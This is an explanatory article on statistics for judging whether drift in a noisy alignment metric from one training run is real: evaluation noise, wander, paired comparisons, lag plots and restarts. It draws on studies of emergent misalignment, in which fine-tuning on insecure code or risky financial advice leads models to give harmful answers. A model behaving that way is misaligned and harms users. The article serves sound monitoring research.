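# Judging whether a drift in a noisy training metric is real: noise floors, trend tests and replication for alignment measurements from a single run

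## What is being measured, and three things "the drift is real" can mean

A step-level alignment metric is a number that researchers compute repeatedly during training to track how aligned a model is, or how far it has moved along a direction linked to misalignment. One example is the share of a chatbot's answers that a grader judges harmful. Plotted against training time, the metric forms a jagged curve that often ends slightly higher than it began. When this drift is about as large as the jumps between neighbouring points, nobody can tell by eye whether training changed the model or the drift is just noise. Statistical methods can help, but they test for different things, and people who call a drift "real" often don't say which of these they have shown.

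### Runs, steps, checkpoints and seeds

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers. Training changes them in small steps. At each step, an algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (how the model's error would change with each weight) and adjusts the weights in a direction that should lower the error. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one training step, which researchers can load later and test repeatedly. A run is one complete training of a model from a given start, with one random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the data order and the initial values of any new weights. Everything else, including the starting model, the data and the size of the steps, is the recipe. Two runs with the same recipe and different seeds end with different weights.

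Many published curves of this kind come from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and especially from work on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues gave that name in 2025 to their finding that a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The amount a model changes per training step varies between such runs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) plots one run in which the model imitated example answers and one in which it learned from rewards, and misalignment appeared in far fewer steps in the imitation run.

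### Three kinds of metric

The most direct metric is a behavioural rate, the share of bad answers a model gives to a set of questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, measured this rate in the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while they fine-tuned it on risky and on sound financial advice in turn. At every 25th checkpoint they asked eight harmless questions, fifty times each, and a second model graded the 400 answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, which excluded gibberish. The paper defines alignment as consistency between a model's outputs and human values, goals and ethical standards.

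Generating and grading hundreds of answers at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. An internal reading avoids this by measuring where the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text, lie along a chosen direction. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built seven such directions, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For harmlessness, they gave the original model five instructions to be safe and five to do the opposite, paired each with 30 questions, and recorded the activations in one layer. The direction *d* is the difference between the average activations under the two sets of instructions, scaled to length one. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through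 the model, averaged the activations into one vector *h*, and computed *h* · *d*. The reading is this value minus its value before fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes the same kind of tracking for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

An internal reading is useful to the extent that it tracks behaviour, which Nghiem and colleagues checked by grading answers at the same checkpoints. They combined the seven readings into one main axis, which accounted for 78.6% of the variation in drift across runs. Two runs of the same LLaMA model moved about equally far along that axis, yet one had 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. A predictor built on all seven readings did better. On held-out datasets, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (those with more than 6% misaligned answers) and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the safe ones. So drift along a single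 axis may be a real movement and still predict the model's behaviour poorly.

A per-update quantity describes a training step instead of a model. It measures how far a gradient *g* points along a chosen direction *d*, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*g*, *d*) = (*g* · *d*) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The value is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Researchers also call this "alignment", though here the word refers to an angle. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the directions where the error surface curves most steeply. The paper proves, for a simple quadratic error surface, that with a constant step size and a distant starting point this alignment first falls and later settles at a high level. An "alignment metric" can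 therefore show a lasting trend that has nothing to do with human values.

The two senses overlap when the direction itself represents something about values. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares gradients with the direction from a safety-trained model's weights back to its weights before that training. The cosines were near 0.006 even where there were significant correlations, because in a space of billions of dimensions almost any two vectors are nearly perpendicular. Restricting the comparison to the 1,000 weights that safety training had moved most raised the cosine in one layer from 0.029 to 0.119 but did not strengthen the correlation. The raw size of a cosine therefore means little without a reference to compare it with.

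### The state of a model and a single update

A behavioural rate and an internal reading are metrics of the model's state, and the state carries the sum of all past updates. If *c*₀ is the metric's value at the start and Δ*ₜ* is what update *t* adds, then after *T* updates

*c_T* = *c*₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*_T*

Suppose every update adds the same tiny push plus random noise that is independent from one update to the next. After 100 updates, the total push is 100 times as large as in one update, but the total noise is typically only about 10 times as large, because the noise partly cancels. A push too weak to detect in any single update can therefore dominate the total change. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern of this sort. The trait signal in the training data had correlations of 0.05 to 0.27 with the effects of single updates and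 0.77 to 0.85 with drift over 200 steps.

The random parts also add up, so even with no push, the state can stray from its starting value and stay away for a long time. Checkpoints a few steps apart tend to score alike because they share nearly all their history. Autocorrelation is the correlation between points in one series a given number of steps apart, and when it is high, random movement can look much like a trend.

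Curves of per-update quantities are read differently. A flat line above zero means that updates keep pushing the state the same way, and a falling line that stays above zero means that they still push it that way, but less directly. The cosine ignores step length, so if the steps shrink while the cosine stays constant, the state moves more and more slowly.

Early updates may not reveal where the state will end up. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers a rare comparison of the start and end of training on one scale. It uses 195 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer fixed in advance. The margin is the log-probability the model gives to the misaligned answer minus the log-probability it gives to the aligned one, and the margin's gradient at the original weights is the direction in which it increases fastest. Nadaf computed the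 cosine of this direction with the first update of each of several fine-tunes, and with the total weight change of each of three finished models known to be broadly misaligned.

| Change in the weights | Cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| First update, insecure code | 0.019 |
| First update, the same code framed as teaching material | 0.018 |
| First update, ordinary benign chat | 0.024 |
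| Total change, three finished misaligned models | 0.003 to 0.004 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

The first update on insecure code scores thousands of times higher than a random direction, but the first update on benign chat scores higher still, so a high score alone doesn't show harmful intent. Only comparing insecure code with the same code under an innocent framing isolates that intent. The difference is small, about 0.0014, but positive in 69% of the 75 groups of related prompts. The finished models, which are misaligned, score five to seven times lower than the first step on insecure code. This comparison is rough because those models were trained on medical, financial and sports advice, not code. A low cosine also doesn't imply a weak effect, because a long path through weight space can end in a quite different direction from its first step.

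Nadaf also measured the finished models' internal activations. These had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for randomly built adapters. This measurement compares only the start and end of training, so Nadaf suggests tracking the activations across checkpoints. That would produce a step-level metric, which would be noisy like any other.

### A constructed example

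The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers fine-tune a model once and save 50 checkpoints at even intervals. At each checkpoint they draw 200 fresh prompts, collect one answer to each, and have a grader mark the misaligned ones. About 10% of the answers, or 20 in 200, are misaligned. A straight line fitted to the 50 misalignment rates rises from roughly 8.5% at the first checkpoint to 11.5% at the last. The drift is this rise of 3.0 percentage points in the fitted line, which amounts to six more misaligned answers in 200.

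The scatter, the standard deviation of the points around the line, is also 3.0 percentage points. Part of it is evaluation noise, which is how much the score of an unchanged checkpoint varies when the researchers evaluate it again, here with another 200 prompts. The rest is wander, which is real movement in the model's score that has no lasting direction over a run. The researchers evaluated each checkpoint once, so their curve mixes the two.

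They would like to compare the 3.0 points with a noise floor, which is the size of change that appears when nothing of interest has changed. There is no single such number, because the sources of noise depend on what is being compared. Two evaluations of one checkpoint differ only by evaluation noise, while a comparison of different checkpoints also includes wander. Comparisons between whole runs add between-run variation, the differences among runs that share a recipe and differ only in seed.

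### Claims A, B and C

Someone who looks at this curve and says that the drift is real may mean any of the following.

- Claim A: these two checkpoints differ.
- Claim B: this run has a lasting trend.
- Claim C: the training recipe produces the trend.

Claim A concerns two fixed sets of weights, say checkpoints 1 and 50. To check it, the researchers evaluate both again with many more prompts. Suppose the rates settle at 8.5% and 11.5%. The two checkpoints differ, and that may be all that matters to someone choosing which one to release. But the run may still have no lasting trend. The model's rate may have made one slow swing, from low early in the run to high late, and might have turned back by checkpoint 70 if training had continued. Using ten thousand prompts at each of the 50 checkpoints would measure that swing more precisely, but would not show whether the rate would turn back.

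Testing claim B therefore requires more data from the same run. Training for longer is best, because it gives a temporary swing time to reverse. Evaluating extra checkpoints between the existing ones helps less, since they resemble their neighbours.

If training continues and the rate keeps climbing, the run does have a lasting trend, but the recipe may still not be what produces it. This seed's data order may have put an unlucky series of examples near the start, and of four new runs with other seeds, two might stay flat, one might fall and one might rise. Seeds can matter that much in practice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found significant emergent misalignment on one seed but not on the other in three of its twelve open models. Testing Claim C therefore requires new runs with other seeds, because extending the same run can't show what other seeds would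 do.

The broader claims do not imply the narrower ones either. A line that rises 3.0 points over 49 intervals rises about 0.06 points from one checkpoint to the next, so a run can have a lasting trend while any two neighbouring checkpoints are practically the same. A recipe may also raise the rate on average while wander hides the rise in the one run plotted.

Even new runs don't show which part of the recipe caused the drift. Rao and colleagues first found that their model became aligned again within a few steps of training on sound financial advice, then resisted further misaligned training. But the sound answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. In Nadaf's fine-tunes, the margin rose by about 39 units on insecure code and about 35 on the innocently framed version, so most of the rise would have happened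 without the bad intent. To attribute a drift to one part of the recipe, researchers have to run a second recipe that differs in that part.

The researchers can order the work by how much compute it takes. Evaluating one checkpoint again takes little and measures the noise in a single point. The steps of the existing run then give a noise floor that includes wander. With both measurements, the researchers can test whether a trend of 3.0 points stands out from a scatter of 3.0. How far the result should change their minds also depends on what they believed beforehand, and this judgment guides whether they start new runs and what they do in the meantime. They make the plot and write the report last, when they know which of the three claims the evidence supports.

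## Measuring the noise in a single point by evaluating one checkpoint again

The way to estimate a noise floor that takes the least compute involves no further training. Researchers evaluate one checkpoint *K* times, the same way they evaluated the points on the curve, and take the standard deviation of the *K* scores as the evaluation noise.

The repeat evaluations have to vary whatever the original evaluations varied from one checkpoint to the next. In the constructed example, each checkpoint got 200 fresh prompts, so each repeat needs 200 fresh prompts too. If the researchers reused one set for all the repeats, they would miss the noise that comes from the choice of prompts and underestimate the noise in this curve.

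A standard deviation estimated from a few repeats is imprecise. With *K* repeats, its relative error is roughly 1/√(2(*K* − 1)), which is 35% for five repeats and 16% for twenty. Twenty repeats of the example's evaluation take 4,000 answers, compared with 10,000 for the whole curve.

### What the binomial formula predicts

When the metric is a share of yes-or-no outcomes, researchers can also calculate the noise. Count an answer as 1 if it is misaligned, which happens with probability *p*, and as 0 otherwise. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the mean of the squares is also *p*, and the variance of one answer is *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of *N* independent answers add up to *Np*(1 − *p*). The misalignment rate is the sum of the answers divided by *N*, which divides the variance by *N*². The standard deviation of the rate, which statisticians call its standard error (SE),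 is therefore

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

For *p* = 0.10 and *N* = 200, this gives √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. The value is 2.0 points at a rate of 8.5% and 2.3 at 11.5%, so 2.1 is close enough to use for the whole curve.

Independent sources of noise add as variances, not as standard deviations. The example's scatter of 3.0 points is a variance of 9.0, and evaluation noise accounts for 4.5 of it. The other 4.5 is wander, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Half the variance in the curve would remain even if the researchers measured every checkpoint perfectly. The split is approximate, since a variance estimated from only 50 data points has a relative error of about 20%.

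The difference between two single evaluations has a standard error of √2 × 2.1 = 3.0 points, so two evaluations of the same checkpoint typically differ by about as much as the entire drift. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) does the same calculation for two models that each scored about 90% on 200 questions, and dismisses a one-point gain as noise.

Measured values can be close to this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a "null test" on two small open models and many fine-tuned versions of them. Each of 40 configurations answered the same 180 questions about self-interest twice, for example whether it would take more resources than its task needed. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases,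 the number expected by chance.

If the repeats vary much more than the formula predicts, something is shifting many answers together. Verma's record contains a likely example, in which two evaluations of the same search agent checkpoint, with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. Even if each average came from only 500 answers, the gap would be about 2.8 standard errors. A difference in the evaluation procedure seems a better explanation than chance, but Verma has not established which figure is right.

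### Four sources of evaluation noise

The model samples its answers, so the same prompt can get a harmless reply once and a harmful one the next time. The prompts are also a sample of those the researchers could have used. The grading model can grade the same answer differently when it sees it again, and the hardware can round numbers differently.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates answer sampling from prompt sampling with the law of total variance. Write *pᵢ* for the chance that prompt *i* draws a misaligned answer, and *p* for the average of these chances. Then

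*p*(1 − *p*) = Var(*pᵢ*) + mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

Wang calls the left side total noise. The variance of the *pᵢ* is data noise, which arises because some prompts are riskier than others and each evaluation samples a different mix of them. The last term is prediction noise, the variation among answers to a given prompt. By definition, the variance of the *pᵢ* is the mean of *pᵢ*² minus *p*², and the last term is *p* minus the mean of *pᵢ*². Adding the two cancels the mean of *pᵢ*² and leaves *p* − *p*², which equals the left side.

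In the example, suppose that a fifth of all prompts get a misaligned answer half the time and the rest never do. The overall rate is still 10%. Prediction noise is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and data noise is 0.04, which add up to the 0.09 from the binomial formula. With 200 prompts, answer sampling alone gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, prompt sampling alone gives 1.4, and both together give 2.1.

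Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most likely next word, removes the noise from answer sampling, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every chance becomes 0 or 1. The prediction noise falls from 1/6 to zero, but the data noise rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Wang found the same pattern in real scores on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where the proportions of the two kinds of noise differed between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 but the total did not. A misalignment metric measured at temperature zero could also fail to detect the behaviour it is meant to track, because a prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in ten will usually draw none at that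 setting.

Researchers isolate the grading model's noise by grading the same answers again. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used one model to grade 200 instances per task ten times each. The uncertainty in the mean scores was small compared with the spread across all models, but about as large as the gap between neighbours in the ranking.

A grader's consistency depends on the task. Kaplan's grader gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it graded 600 replies again, and it accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability in his comparisons. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. Numerical scores are harder to reproduce than labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports that when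 312 outputs were each graded three times, only 68.6% got the same score every time.

The 2.1 points already include the grader's random errors, as long as those errors are independent from one answer to the next, because the *p* in the binomial formula is the chance that an answer is labeled "misaligned", whether the model or the grader is responsible. Changing the grader partway along the curve is much worse, because it can shift every later point in the same direction. Kaplan argues that a grader's constant biases cancel when it rates the model before and after a change, but for a rate they cancel only partly. A grader that misses 10% of misaligned answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others would turn a true rise of 3.0 points into a measured rise of 2.6.

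The last source of noise is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding a long list of numbers in a different order can slightly change the sum. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) discuss this in *OpGuard* as a problem for debugging training runs, but it can also affect a model's answers. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Researchers can remove some of this variation by fixing settings such as random seeds and the choice of numerical routines, but some remains.

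Kaplan found that one unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, and he warns against treating a difference of that size between two models as drift if they ran on different instances. Ordinary resampling also gave differences of about 3 points, so his figures are not evidence that the servers added noise. It is still safer to run the repeats on the software and hardware that produced the curve.

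### What a fixed prompt set hides

Many teams ask the same prompts at every checkpoint, as Rao and colleagues did with their eight questions. Evaluating one checkpoint again on that set measures the noise from answer sampling and grading, but not from prompt sampling. In the illustration with the risky fifth of prompts, a team would find 1.6 points of noise instead of 2.1.

Wang makes the same objection to judging noise from the jaggedness of a training curve. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, another answers 52, and both give the same answers every time. Their scores have no visible noise, but each could easily move by 5 on another 100 questions of the same kind, so the difference of 2 means little. Internal readings are an extreme case, because a second reading of a checkpoint with the same prompts and no sampled answers will be almost identical to the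 first, however unrepresentative the prompts are.

For a fixed set, Wang uses a better way to estimate the noise from answer sampling than taking the standard deviation of *K* total scores. He computes the variance of the *K* answers to each prompt, averages these variances over the prompts and divides by *N*. In his simulation, with 100 questions answered five times each and every answer a coin flip, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller than that of the simple one. The advantage is smaller for rare behaviour, and works out at a factor of about 33 when the chance is 10% on every question.

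The missing noise matters if the conclusion is that the model itself became more misaligned. A company can ignore it if it cares only about those particular prompts, perhaps because they make up a release test. An unusually provocative set of prompts raises the whole curve, so that part of the error cancels when checkpoints are compared. But training may affect some prompts far more than others, and a small set can happen to contain many of the prompts it affects most.

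Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which set how the step size changes during training. They wanted a schedule that taught the narrow task equally well but left the model better aligned in general. Their measure was the largest gap in alignment score between two runs where the better-aligned run also had the lower training loss (its error on the training data). A grading model rated how harmless each answer was from 0 to 100.

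| Questions | Largest gap, harmfulness questions | Largest gap, general user questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15.72 | 18.76 |
| 50 | 9.55 | 10.18 |
| 100 | 4.92 | 8.71 |
| 200 | – | 4.05 |
| 320 | 2.14 | – |

A difference of 16 or 19 points with 24 questions almost disappears with a few hundred, though on its own it might look like evidence of a safer schedule. The large gaps must come mainly from which questions were in the set, because the sampling error in the answers is too small to explain them. The model answered each harmfulness question 100 times, so even the smallest set produced 2,400 answers. If single answers had a standard deviation as large as 40 points, the answer-sampling error of their mean would be only 0.8 points.

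These figures overstate the noise in an ordinary comparison, because each is a maximum over many pairs of runs. The gap on the harmfulness questions also fell by a factor of seven when the number of questions rose from 24 to 320, whereas independent sampling would predict a factor of less than four. One likely reason is that the measure counts only pairs that go against the general trend, which become rarer as the scores become more precise. The trend also became clearer, with the correlation between training loss and the harmless score rising from 0.45 to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the measure is unreliable on a small benchmark.

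### Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts

A fixed set has one great advantage when the aim is to compare two checkpoints. If both answer the same prompts, researchers can subtract the scores prompt by prompt and work with the differences. Writing *a* and *b* for the two checkpoints' scores on a prompt,

Var(*a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*)

The covariance is positive when both checkpoints tend to fail on the same prompts, which is likely for two checkpoints of one run. In the illustration, if the same fifth of prompts is risky at both checkpoints, the per-prompt variance of the difference falls from 0.18 to 0.18 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.10. With 200 prompts and one answer to each, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.0 to 2.2 points.

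This paired standard error is calculated from how much the differences vary across prompts, so unlike the jaggedness of a fixed-prompt curve, it also accounts for prompt sampling. If the set contains several versions of one question, their results tend to move together, and researchers have to treat them as a group. Miller found that grouping related questions roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

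Pairing removes the noise that the two checkpoints share. Most of the remaining noise comes from answer sampling, which researchers can reduce by averaging several answers to each prompt. Wang shows the combined effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. The last column gives the smallest difference that would reach the conventional 5% significance level.

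| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Either method alone takes the threshold from 11 points to 8, and both together take it to between 2 and 4.

Results from neighbouring checkpoints can substitute for repeated answers from one checkpoint. Wang compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. One run's curve stayed above the other's, but an unpaired analysis could not distinguish the runs, and a paired analysis gave a *z*-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of only 1.7. When Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the *z*-score rose to 3.5. Averaging five independent answers per task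 would multiply the *z*-score by up to √5, or about 2.2, so the rise is about what we would expect from reducing the noise from answer sampling.

This result is about the gap between two runs and doesn't carry over directly to drift within one run. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints works because the model changes little between them while its sampled answers vary, so the average still includes any slow wander in the model. In the constructed example, averaging five neighbouring points would cut the evaluation noise from 2.1 points to about 0.9, but if all five fell within the same slow swing, the swing would remain. Wang's data also come entirely from tests whose questions have correct answers, so the balance between noise from answer sampling and noise from prompt sampling may be different for misalignment.

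### Evaluating the two end checkpoints again

Testing claim A, that these two checkpoints differ, mostly requires collecting enough answers. With the original 200 answers at each checkpoint, a difference of 3.0 points has a standard error of 3.0 points, so *z* is 1. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, the size of change that a test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time. For two single measurements on this curve, that would be 8.4 points.

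Now suppose that the re-evaluation that settled the rates at 8.5% and 11.5% used 5,000 fresh prompts at each checkpoint, with one answer to each. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.085 × 0.915 / 5,000 + 0.115 × 0.885 / 5,000) = 0.006

or 0.6 points. The change of 3.0 points now stands at *z* = 5, which chance would produce less than once in a million times. The work takes 10,000 answers, as many as the whole original curve, but puts them all where claim A needs them.

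Five thousand answers per checkpoint do not always give this precision. If they came from 200 prompts with 25 answers each, and each checkpoint used a separate sample of 200 prompts, the prompt sampling in the illustration would keep the standard error at about 2 points. Using the same 200 prompts at both checkpoints could reduce it to roughly 0.4, provided that training shifted the results on all the risky prompts by similar amounts.

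The researchers should choose the checkpoints to re-evaluate by their position in the run. The lowest and highest points on the curve are probably extreme partly by luck. If the researchers picked those, the new scores would still be fair estimates for the two checkpoints, but the researchers would have to discard the original scores instead of averaging them with the new ones.

Claim B, that the run has a lasting trend, is still uncertain even at *z* = 5. Because of wander, the model's true rate at any checkpoint typically lies about 2.1 points above or below the run's underlying line. In a run with no trend, the difference between the true rates at two distant checkpoints would have a standard deviation of √(4.5 + 4.5) = 3.0 points. Evaluation noise raises this only to 3.06, so the same 3.0-point change gives about *z* = 1 when testing for a trend. A run without a trend would show a change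 at least that large about a third of the time. Unlimited answers at both checkpoints would reduce the standard deviation only from 3.06 to 3.00.

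## Estimating the noise floor from the steps of one run

Evaluating one checkpoint repeatedly measures evaluation noise but not wander, because the weights never change. The logged curve contains both, and researchers can estimate their combined size from its existing points. Common methods give different estimates for the same curve because they treat slow movement in the score differently.

In the constructed example, the wander in the model's true rate has a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring checkpoints. Evaluation noise is independent from checkpoint to checkpoint and makes up half the variance, so the logged points have an autocorrelation of only 0.4. The researchers see the 0.4 and have to work back to the 0.8. The logged points have a variance of 9.0, so the covariance between neighbours is 0.4 × 9.0 = 3.6. All of it must come from the wander, because the noise is independent.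 Dividing it by the wander's variance of 4.5 gives the wander's correlation, 3.6 / 4.5 = 0.8.

### Three estimates from the same 50 points

The most familiar estimate is the standard deviation of the points on a plateau, a stretch of the run where the metric seems to have stopped moving:

*s*² = Σ(*xₜ* − *x̄*)² / (*n* − 1)

Here *x̄* is the mean of the *n* points. The formula assumes that the level is constant over the stretch, and using the result elsewhere assumes that the noise is the same throughout the run. Researchers who pick a stretch because it looks flat will tend to pick a quiet one. A short stretch also hides slow wander, because its mean moves with it. In the example, ten neighbouring checkpoints would typically have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, not 3.0. The noise in a yes-or-no metric also depends on the rate. With 200 answers, evaluation noise is 0.7 points at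 a rate of 1% and 2.1 points at 10%, so a plateau from before the misalignment appeared gives too low a floor for later checkpoints.

If no stretch is flat, researchers can fit a line and use the residuals *rₜ*, the distances of the points from it:

*s*² = Σ*rₜ*² / (*n* − 2)

The scatter around the fitted line is 3.0 points in the example. The standard deviation of all 50 points without subtracting the line would be 3.1, so the drift adds very little. The method assumes that the underlying movement is linear. If the rate jumps within a few checkpoints and then stays level, a straight line can't follow it, and the residuals count part of the jump as noise. A flexible curve has the opposite problem because it follows the wander and removes it from the residuals. Even a straight line removes some of the wander when the wander is slow.

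Successive differences avoid the need for a line or a plateau:

*s*² = Σ(*xₜ*₊₁ − *xₜ*)² / (2(*n* − 1))

The 2 is there because the difference between two independent values has twice the variance of one. *The mean square successive difference* (Kent, Hart and colleagues, 1941) treats this estimator. A steady drift hardly affects it, because in the example the line rises only 0.06 points between neighbouring checkpoints. But subtracting neighbours also removes the wander they share, leaving only 4.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9 of its variance. Adding the variance of the evaluation noise gives 5.4, or a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Saving checkpoints more often would lower this figure further, towards the 2.1 points from evaluation noise alone. If the team uses the same prompts every time, most of the noise from prompt sampling cancels too.

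Both 3.0 and 2.3 points are correct noise estimates for this curve, but they serve different purposes. The smaller one describes how much neighbouring measurements differ, and it is too small to use for judging a drift across the whole run.

### The gap between 3.0 and 2.3

For independent points around a straight line, the last two formulas estimate the same quantity. A gap between them is therefore evidence of slow wander. The von Neumann ratio puts a number on it:

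*η* = Σ(*xₜ*₊₁ − *xₜ*)² / Σ(*xₜ* − *x̄*)²

The von Neumann ratio lies between 0 and 4. Values near 2 indicate little correlation between neighbours, and smaller values indicate positive correlation (Weisstein, *von Neumann Ratio*). In the example, the residuals give 2 × 5.4 / 9.0 = 1.2. For 50 independent points, the ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so 1.2 is nearly three standard deviations below 2. Von Neumann derived the ratio's distribution for independent points in *Distribution of the Ratio of the Mean Square Successive Difference* (1941).

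The ratio has to be calculated from the residuals, because a trend also makes neighbouring raw points resemble each other. On the raw points, it would be 1.1. Statisticians call the ratio calculated from residuals the Durbin–Watson statistic. A ratio near 2 doesn't rule out wander, since evaluation noise can hide it. If the researchers had collected only 50 answers at each checkpoint, the same wander would have given a ratio of 1.7, which could easily be chance.

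### Differences at longer lags

Successive differences compare points one checkpoint apart. Repeating the calculation for points 2, 5 or 10 checkpoints apart shows how the differences grow with distance. Suppose the logged score is a starting level plus three parts: a steady drift of *u* per checkpoint, a random walk, and independent evaluation noise with standard deviation *m*. In a random walk, the model's score takes an independent random step between checkpoints, here with standard deviation *w*, and nothing pulls it back. Over *k* checkpoints,

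*xₜ*₊*ₖ* − *xₜ* = *ku* + (*k* random steps) + (two evaluation errors)

The random parts are independent, so their variances add up. The mean squared difference is then

*D*(*k*) = 2*m*² + *kw*² + *k*²*u*²

Evaluation noise adds the same amount to *D*(*k*) at every lag *k*, so a plot of *D*(*k*) against *k* is flat if there is only evaluation noise. A random walk adds an amount proportional to *k*, which turns the plot into a sloping straight line. Drift adds an amount proportional to *k*², which bends the plot upward if the drift is noticeable. Extending the line back to *k* = 0 gives 2*m*², which researchers can compare with the noise from evaluating one checkpoint again. If the two disagree, either the repeated evaluations left out a source of noise or the model changed quickly between neighbouring checkpoints.

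Wander is not always a random walk. In the example it has a typical size of 2.1 points and tends to return to the line, so its contribution to *D*(*k*) levels off as *k* grows. The table compares the expected *D*(*k*) for the example, in squared percentage points, with that of a random walk that has the same *D*(1). The example's values assume that the correlation in its wander is multiplied by 0.8 with each additional checkpoint of lag. Both columns include the example's drift.

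| Lag *k* | Wander that returns (the example) | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 15.1 | 18.1 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 27.4 |
| 20 | 19.4 | 46.5 |

The two are nearly the same at lag 2 but far apart at lag 10. The difference matters for judging the drift. A random walk with these steps would typically travel 9 points from the first checkpoint to the last with no underlying trend, so a rise of 3.0 is unremarkable. The term *k*²*u*² would overtake *kw*² only after about 480 checkpoints. The scatter around a fitted line would not reveal the walk, because the line follows much of the walk's movement. With the same evaluation noise, the checkpoints would lie about 3.2 points from their line, against 3.0 in the example.

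A lag plot from 50 points is rough. At lag 20 there are 30 pairs, but they overlap so heavily that they cover only two or three separate stretches of training. A single slow swing in the metric can bend the right-hand side of the plot upward just as drift would, and one curve isn't enough to tell the two apart. A sensible limit is to interpret only lags up to about a quarter of the run's length.

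Engineers who test clocks worked on the same problem decades earlier, because a clock's frequency has fast noise, slow wander and steady ageing. They use the Allan variance, which is half the mean squared difference between neighbouring averages, each taken over a chosen length of time. When each average contains a single reading, this is the successive-difference formula. For longer times, they average the readings in blocks, so independent noise shrinks as the blocks grow, whereas in a lag plot it stays constant. In the example, blocks of five checkpoints would lower the Allan deviation (the square root of the Allan variance) from 2.3 points to 1.6, whereas it would fall to 1.0 if the noise were independent.

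A 2008 handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, advises against using the ordinary standard deviation for this work, because with some kinds of slow noise it keeps growing as more readings come in. Howe, Allan and Barnes explained why the Allan variance is preferable in *Properties of Signal Sources and Measurement Methods* (1981). In the handbook's simulation of a rubidium clock, the Allan deviation halved as the averaging time went from 15 minutes to four hours, then drift made it more than triple by five days. Removing the drift from the data eliminated that rise.

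Another test in the handbook uses the lag-1 autocorrelation of the series' successive differences. The differences of a pure random walk are its independent steps, so their autocorrelation is 0. For independent noise it is −0.5, because each reading enters one difference with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. NIST reports that autocorrelation methods work well from about 30 readings. But the differences would have an autocorrelation of −0.43 in the example and −0.42 in its random-walk version. With this much evaluation noise, only autocorrelations at longer lags could distinguish the two.

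### Restarting from a saved checkpoint

These estimates all come from one training run, so drift and wander have to be distinguished by their shapes. Researchers can separate them more directly by copying a saved checkpoint *K* times and continuing to train each copy with a different random order of batches. They then measure the spread of the scores across copies at intervals such as 1, 10 and 100 steps. The copies share the same recipe, so their average movement estimates the drift from the checkpoint onward, and their spread estimates the noise. If nothing pulls the copies back, the variance between them grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the variance levels off, the wander is mean-reverting.

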